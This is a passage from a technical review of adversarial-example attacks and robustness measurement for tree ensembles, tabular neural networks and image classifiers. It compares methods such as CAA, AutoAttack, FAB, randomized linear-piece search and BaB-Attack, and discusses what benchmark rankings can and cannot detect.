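SignOPT and HSJA use only the predicted class and follow the boundary. Cube randomly changes a few columns at a time. LT-Attack overestimates d* by at most 25% on these data sets, while HSJA overestimates it almost thirtyfold on web spam, where the boundary is closest, so a small d* doesn't guarantee that an attack's estimate will be close to it. The comparison is rougher for forest cover and HIGGS, because the exact method took so long (52 minutes per row on HIGGS) that Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 50 rows, compared with 500 for the attacks.

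Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on d* more quickly by grouping trees instead of trying every combination. Their method uses the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common point. On HIGGS, their bound averages 0.0022 and takes 1.3 seconds per row, while the exact distance in their tests averages 0.0028 and takes over an hour.

These distances treat every column as continuous, so they can understate how far away the nearest valid violation is. In a column of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the smallest possible change is 0.01 of the range, more than ten times the average d* for web spam.

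Hardening a tree ensemble against one kind of change can also make it easier to fool with others. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, adding images with up to 28 changed pixels to the training data. Attackers then had to change more pixels to cause an error than with ordinary boosted trees, but the distances needed to cause an error fell under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Before hardening, the tree ensembles were the easiest of the seven models to fool. The neural network's distances came from attacks and may be overestimates, but a simpler model with exact distances was also harder to fool than the trees.

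### Gradient attacks and evolutionary search on neural networks

Neural networks for tabular data have gradients that attacks can follow. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counts 61 attacks on tabular models and reports that most of the gradient attacks derive from image attacks. Only six of the 61 combine different search strategies.

Simonetto and colleagues tested one such hybrid, CAA, which runs a gradient attack called CAPGD and then an evolutionary search called MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD fails. CAPGD subtracts a penalty for each broken constraint from the loss it tries to maximise. After each step, it recalculates any column whose value is determined by the others. It takes ten steps from the clean row and ten from a random point, and halves its step size when progress stalls. MOEVA creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations and favours those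 that come closest to fooling the network, stay close to the original row and break few constraints.

They used four data sets and five network designs, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. If a network stores categories as plain zeros and ones, no category can change within this radius, because a change costs 1.41. They attacked only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic. Averaging their accuracies over the five designs gives the share of correctly classified rows that each attack broke:

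| Data set | Columns | Rules linking columns | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing addresses) | 63 | 14 | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | about 10 | 73% | 73% | 81% |
| WiDS (intensive-care survival) | 186 | about 30 | 38% | 30% | 41% |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 756 | 360 | 0% | 32% | 32% |

Across all networks, MOEVA broke 953 rows that CAPGD missed, and CAPGD broke 477 that MOEVA missed. CAPGD broke about 6,700 in total, so it missed at least an eighth of the rows known to be vulnerable. The 953 may be too low, because it appears to leave out rows that a third attack also broke. Even so, gradient attacks do as well as search on two data sets and better on a third, in a fraction of the computing time, but they fail completely on CTU.

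### Distance, constraints or flat gradients

A small slack can't explain CAPGD's failure on CTU. On one design, TabNet, CAA found a counterexample within a radius of 0.25 of every correctly classified row. At the radius of 0.5, the ball therefore reached at least 0.25 past the nearest counterexample, and CAPGD still found nothing. When the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, accuracy fell to zero on two more designs. Giving CAPGD more steps made no difference. The misclassified regions could still be thin.

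Constraints are a more likely cause of CAPGD's zero success rate on CTU. The dataset has 360 rules, and CAPGD's repair step can fix only columns whose values a rule determines exactly. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row as a failed attack, so CAPGD may have often fooled the networks, but only with invalid rows. Flat gradients would also produce a zero success rate. Running CAPGD without constraints and counting every misclassified row, valid or not, could separate the two explanations. If it still found none, flat gradients would be the cause.

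On the loan data, CAPGD's success rate fell from 73% to 55% when Simonetto and colleagues switched off the constraint repair after each step, which is direct evidence that constraints matter there. On URL and WiDS, the repair hardly mattered, but step size did. With a fixed step-size schedule instead of an adaptive one, the rate fell from 63% to 49% on URL and from 38% to 17% on WiDS.

An older gradient attack, CPGD, did far worse at the same radius, with success rates of 2% on URL, 1% on WiDS and zero on the other two datasets. This is probably in part because its steps shrink so quickly. With ten iterations, its published schedule makes each step a tenth as long as the one before. If the gradients have length 1, all ten steps add up to less than 0.06, about a ninth of the radius. Someone who tested only with CPGD might have mistaken this short reach for evidence that violations were rare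 or hard to find.

More slack sometimes made the attacks worse. On the loan data, the STG network's accuracy under CAA was 38.5% with a radius of 1 and 48.9% with a radius of 5. The larger ball contains every counterexample in the smaller one, so the true accuracy can't rise with the radius. CAA must therefore have missed violations for at least a tenth of the rows at the larger radius. Accuracy also rose in three other networks, by smaller amounts. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD misses more digits when the slack is small, but here the attack found fewer violations as the slack grew, perhaps because it had much more space to search with the same budget.

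### What larger tests add

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), by the same researchers, applied CAA to more than 200 models. It added a malware data set with 24,222 columns and several ways of making networks more robust. CAA lowered accuracy on malware by at most two percentage points, and the paper calls these models completely robust. That claim is too strong, because CAA can't prove that no violation exists. RLN, one of the five CTU designs from the earlier tests, also seemed almost unaffected until a longer search found a violation for every row.

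Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in many cases, including from 7.9% to 70.3% for one design on the loan data. These accuracies cover only the class under attack, so a network can improve its score by predicting that class more often. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on clean rows was 98.4% on WiDS and 0.0% on the loan data, which suggests that training sometimes shifted the whole boundary towards one class or the other.

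Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that obey the constraints with attacks that ignore them. With ordinary training, a network's accuracy under one kind of attack did not predict its accuracy under the other. They warn that ignoring constraints makes networks look more robust than they are. Although an attack without constraints has more inputs to choose from, it may stop at an impossible row without searching for a valid violation nearby.

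None of these tests measures d* for a neural network on tabular data. A success rate at a fixed radius shows only that some violations lie within that radius, and recent studies that measure the distance directly seem to be few. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, come close with a gradient-free attack that searches along the boundary. They report that it succeeds on nearly the whole test set, against models ranging from classical classifiers to pipelines built on language models. This is strong evidence that violations are common, but it doesn't show how near they are. Exact distances have been computed for trees, and Paiton and colleagues took measurements in many directions around photographs, but neither approach has a well-established counterpart for neural networks on tabular data.

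## Changes to the search that find what gradient attacks miss

On tabular data, an evolutionary search found counterexamples for hundreds of rows where a gradient attack had found none. A second attack can also show why the first one failed if it changes only one part of the search. If shorter steps find the counterexample, the old steps were probably too long, and if a new loss finds it, the old loss was unsuitable. Most published remedies change several parts at once, so they rarely isolate one cause, but they can rule some out.

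### Steps, losses and restarts

AutoAttack, the package that found none of the planted counterexamples Zhou and colleagues kept, combines several remedies. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, which starts with long steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other attacks the rival classes one at a time with a margin-based loss. The third attack, FAB, works along the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient because it changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

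The margin-based loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, for a correctly classified input, it equals

−m / (z₁ − z₃),

where m is the margin and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 30, 20 and 10, the DLR loss is −0.5. If we multiply the scores by ten, it is still −0.5, while the cross-entropy loss falls from about 0.00005 to practically zero. The DLR loss therefore doesn't flatten when the scores are large. It does need a third class, so it can't be used in this form on Zhou and colleagues' two-class networks.

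AttackBench provides some evidence on which of these changes matter. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones prevent the gradient's length from determining the step's length. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the two forms of APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5% against the smallest known perturbations. The Basic Iterative Method, essentially PGD without a random start, scored 94.6%. Adaptive steps and a better loss together therefore gained only about three points on those networks.

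Restarts can make an attack worse when the computing budget is fixed. One code library runs APGD from five random starts instead of one, and its version scored about 26% under the ℓ1 norm, compared with 91% for the original code. The extra starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller radii. Restarts can still be useful, but they compete with longer runs for the same computing time.

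The evidence on losses is less clear. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one library's version of APGD scored 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 39%. Cinà and colleagues note that the library uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. But the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so either the loss matters much more on ImageNet or they differ in some other way.

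*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct way to find the cause: examining the failed run itself. The checks include whether the gradient was zero, whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped, and whether the attack passed through a counterexample but returned a later point. Another check removes the limit on the size of the change. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is usually at fault.

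A run that ends in a competing minimum can pass all four of these checks even when the ball contains a counterexample. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a narrow dip, the attack follows a steady gradient away from the dip and stops at t = 0, where the margin is 0.2. It finds no counterexample on the way, and with no limit on t it would eventually reach a negative margin.

### Rescaling the scores

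A flat loss is the easiest cause to test, because we can change the loss without changing the classifier's predictions. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, did this for binary networks, which save memory by restricting every weight to −1 or 1. These networks had seemed unusually robust. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, but the binary version was still 27% accurate after PGD ran from one starting point per image, and 18% after twenty.

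Their remedy multiplies all the scores by a positive number β before computing the cross-entropy loss. This changes neither the ranking of the classes nor the decision boundary. For example, rounding erases the loss gradient at a margin of 200, but β = 0.02 reduces that margin to 4 in the loss, which makes the gradient usable again.

Choosing β involves a trade-off because a very small value also shrinks the gradient. One version of the method sets β from how strongly the scores respond to changes in the input, then lowers it if necessary to keep the probability of the correct class at or below 99%. The other tries a range of values and keeps the one for which the loss gradient changes fastest with the input. Gupta and Ajanthan report that both versions add very little computing time.

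The table gives the accuracy that remains for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under each attack, using the first version of the rescaling:

| Network | PGD | PGD with DLR loss | APGD with DLR loss | Square Attack | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Binary weights | 27.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Binary weights and activations | 8.6% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 21.5% | 0.03% |
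| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| Binary weights, adversarially trained | 41.3% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 40.8% |

For the network with binary weights, the loss was clearly the problem. Changing only the loss took PGD from missing 27% of the images to missing none, while the counterexamples, their depth and the step size stayed the same. After adversarial training, rescaling gained at most 1.6 percentage points, so a flat loss explains few of the remaining failures there, if they are failures at all.

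The ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so Gupta and Ajanthan infer that rescaling turned zero entries into nonzero ones. But rescaling can also change the attack's direction. With several classes, the gradient of the rescaled loss is

β · Σ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z_correct),

where the sum covers the rival classes and pⱼ is the rescaled probability of rival j. A large β concentrates the attack on the closest rival, while a small one spreads it over all of them. This probably explains why a fixed β of 0.1 made PGD worse on the adversarially trained ordinary network, leaving an accuracy of 61.3% instead of 48.7%.

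With two classes, the sum has only one term, so rescaling changes the gradient's length but not its direction. This can help sign-based PGD only where rounding had produced zeros. It would reveal Zhou and colleagues' planted points only if the gradient in those networks had been rounded to zero.

### Moving along the boundary

An attack can also reach the right misclassified region but stop too far from the clean input. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack addresses this by projecting both the current point and the clean input at every step. Like DeepFool, it replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation. It then finds the point on this flat boundary nearest to each of them and moves to a weighted average of the two.

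The original loan classifier illustrates this under ℓ2. Suppose FAB has reached (0.20, 0.50), a misclassified point 0.30 from the clean applicant at (0.50, 0.50). The margin there is −0.20. The nearest boundary point to it is (0.224, 0.532), and the nearest to the clean applicant is (0.416, 0.388). Averaging these two boundary points with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives (0.243, 0.518), which is also on the boundary but only 0.26 from the clean applicant.

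FAB overshoots the projections slightly so that the new point is usually on the wrong side. Each time the model misclassifies the point, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the clean input, then projects again. Repeating these steps brings the point close to (0.416, 0.388), which is at the true minimum distance of 0.14. FAB needs no chosen step size, because the projections determine how far the attack moves. Each step needs the difference between two scores' gradients. One backward pass can compute this, but Cinà and colleagues found code for FAB that uses two.

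FAB can't reach a counterexample by following a boundary that doesn't lead to it. In the changed loan classifier, FAB's first projection from the clean applicant leads to the straight boundary, as DeepFool's first step does. The pocket is closer, but its boundary doesn't connect to the straight one, so FAB would need to start in or near the pocket to find it.

### Searching one linear piece at a time

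A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each one. Finding the nearest misclassified input within one region is therefore a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global one. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses this fact to search one region at a time.

In the tiny network from the section on exact solvers, PGD gets stuck wherever the one hidden unit is off. On the piece where the unit is on, the misclassified point nearest to the clean applicant under ℓ2 is (0.66, 0.42), at a distance of 0.18. Once the search draws any random point from that piece, it finds exactly this point.

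A real network has too many pieces to check them all, so Croce and Hein start from DeepFool's answer and draw at most 1,531 random points per image, solving the problem on each new piece they find. They draw some of the points near the best counterexample so far, and others near up to ten alternatives that are at most 1.5 times as far from the image. Keeping the alternatives helps the search leave a poor area.

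On two networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, the search matched the exact minimum distance for all 50 digits tested. The Carlini–Wagner attack, then the strongest competitor, overestimated that distance by 3% on average in one network and 7% in the other, and by up to 45% on single digits. On 16 of 18 larger networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance was 1.3% to 9.0% longer than the search's. Croce and Hein count a seventeenth in the search's favor because the Carlini–Wagner attack failed outright on 12.2% of the digits in that network, although the attack did slightly better than the search on the rest.

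The search also made large errors. On one digit in that seventeenth network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a perturbation only 27% as long as the search's. In another network, Croce and Hein reran the search on 79 digits where its result had been more than 5% worse than the attack's, starting each run from the previous result. After seven runs, the search had found a shorter perturbation than the attack on 24 of them. More sampling helps, but Croce and Hein acknowledge that random points land mostly in large pieces. A counterexample confined to a few tiny pieces is therefore still hard to find.

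Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, made each problem about a thousand times faster to solve by moving the work to graphics processors. The largest network they attacked has 2.8 million units, while the earlier limit was about 10,000. The gain was greatest on a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ changes but tested under ℓ2. The table gives the share of 500 digits that survived each attack:

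| ℓ2 radius | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | Search over linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

PGD missed counterexamples even when they were well inside the ball. At a radius of 1.5, the search found counterexamples for 74.2% of the digits. At a radius of 2.0, PGD found none for 53.6%. These shares add up to 127.8%, so at least 27.8% of the digits belong to both groups. For each of these digits, the ball of radius 2.0 extended at least 0.5 past the nearest boundary point, yet PGD failed from 10,000 starts. The regions of wrong answers could still be thin.

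PGD was at a disadvantage because it took only 40 steps per start, each a quarter of the radius long, and steps of that length could jump over a thin region. The Carlini–Wagner attack took far more steps and still did worse than PGD at most radii, so long steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Unlike PGD, the search also starts from training images of other classes, which could matter just as much. It begins on the wrong side of the boundary and moves inwards, so a flat gradient or a competing minimum near the clean digit can't stop it from getting across. Starting PGD or FAB from the same images would show whether the starting points or the exact solutions on each piece made the difference.

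On CIFAR-10 photographs, the search had little advantage. It was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best attack, but the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly better on average. The search took 150 hours for 500 photographs on one graphics processor, compared with 55 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 18 hours per radius for PGD with 10,000 restarts, and less than a minute for DeepFool.

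### Branch and bound as an attack

Random sampling provides no basis for choosing between unexplored pieces. BaB-Attack, introduced in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), chooses between them using the bounds that verifiers compute. It searches over which hidden units are on and which are off. Fixing one unit's state splits the problem in two, and a verifier then computes a lower bound on the margin in each half. If the bound is positive, that half contains no counterexample and the search discards it.

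In the tiny network, the search needs only one split, on whether the unit is on or off. With the unit off, the lower bound is 0.3, so the search discards that half. With the unit on, the problem is linear, and solving it always gives the counterexample that PGD misses from most of its starts.

On a larger network, BaB-Attack begins with PGD from random starts. If PGD fails, BaB-Attack puts the points with the lowest positive margins into a pool of near misses. It then runs two searches at the same time.

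The first works from the top down. In each round, it splits every remaining subproblem on D more units, which turns one subproblem into 2ᴰ. It computes all the bounds together on graphics processors and keeps K of the new subproblems, chosen at random. A subproblem with a negative lower bound LB has a weight of

exp(−0.1 · LB),

and one with a positive bound has a weight of zero. For bounds of −30, −10 and 0.2, the chances of being drawn first are 88%, 12% and zero. This allows the search to fix many units quickly, whereas a verifier has to deal with every subproblem before it can prove anything. The most promising subproblems then go to a mixed-integer solver, which has far fewer units left to decide. To reduce its work further, BaB-Attack can also fix units according to patterns that near misses in the pool have in common.

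The second search works from the bottom up, starting from a near miss. It keeps most of the network's units in the states they have at that input and lets the solver set the states of the rest. This can find a counterexample on a nearby linear piece even if the gradient at the near miss points elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on inputs that no verifier could prove safe and that had survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, according to Zhang's slides for the paper *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. It found counterexamples for some of them, which restarts and AutoAttack's better losses had missed. It also succeeded more often than a mixed-integer solver given the whole problem, and was about ten times as fast, though it is still much slower than a gradient attack. When it fails on one of these inputs, there may be no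 counterexample, or the search may have missed one.

The weights could make the search less likely to find violations with a margin barely below zero. As the search fixes more units, the bounds get closer to the true lowest margins. A subproblem whose lowest margin is −0.01, the training target for the planted points, gets a weight of about 1 when its bound is tight. A subproblem with a loose bound of −30 gets a weight of 20, even if it contains no counterexample. The pool of near misses also comes from gradient attacks, so it may lead the second search to places far from a hidden counterexample.

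According to Zhang, BaB-Attack became part of the verifier α,β-CROWN in 2022. α,β-CROWN later missed nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' planted points, but BaB-Attack may not have been running, so the result isn't necessarily a test of it.

### Collecting varied counterexamples for training

All these methods stop at the first counterexample or keep only the nearest, but a network may have several unrelated regions of wrong answers around one input. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, from December 2025, uses the verifier Marabou to collect up to ten counterexamples per image. After each one, it adds a condition that excludes a small area around that point and runs Marabou again. If one pixel of the counterexample was 0.5, the next counterexample might need a value below 0.4999 or above 0.5001 for that pixel. If Marabou finds nothing, the method increases the search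 radius slightly.

The counterexamples then serve as extra training data in active learning, where a program chooses which images people should label next so that fewer labels are needed. Each counterexample gets the label of the image it came from, so nobody has to label it. The comparison instead used extra images generated by FGSM with different step lengths.

On CIFAR-10, with images chosen at random for labelling, average accuracy over the training rounds was 38.8% with Marabou's counterexamples, 37.0% with FGSM's and 37.1% with neither. On MNIST, again with images chosen at random, accuracy was higher with FGSM's counterexamples than with Marabou's, at 85.2% against 84.1%. These are accuracies on unmodified test images, so they don't show whether the training removed any hidden counterexamples.

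*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* attributes the gains to more varied counterexamples. For randomly chosen MNIST digits, the average distance between counterexamples in the network's last hidden layer was 36.6 with Marabou and 26.5 with FGSM. But these figures come from differently trained networks, whose hidden layers may not share a scale, and the two methods used different radii. The method also doesn't guarantee variety, because the excluded areas are so small that Marabou could return almost the same point again.

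Single-step FGSM is a weak baseline. PGD from many random starts might produce equally varied counterexamples in a fraction of the time, since each Marabou query could take up to 30 minutes on networks with a single hidden layer of 32 or 128 units. Without a comparison with PGD, the gains don't show that Marabou reached regions that a good gradient attack would have missed.

### What rankings of attacks can detect

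AttackBench made comparisons between attacks fairer by giving each the same budget, but it can't detect when every attack misses the same counterexample. Its reference distances come from its own attacks, which all use gradients, so a pocket of counterexamples close to a photograph doesn't affect any score if every attack misses it. No single attack scored 100%, so Cinà and colleagues recommend combining several, which helps only if at least one of them finds the counterexample.

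The score also gives little weight to the most robust images, so an attack can score well while often failing on them. An image with reference distance d contributes to the score in proportion to ε₀ − d, where ε₀ is the largest reference distance. For example, if three images have reference distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, an attack can score 0.4/0.5, or 80%, by matching the first distance and failing completely on the other two images.

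Cinà and colleagues planned to add attacks that don't use gradients, which would make the reference distances less dependent on a single kind of search. In the 2026 verification contest, verifiers found dozens of planted counterexamples that SuperSimple's PGD search had missed. A ranking based only on gradient attacks would not have counted these as misses if its other attacks had missed them too.
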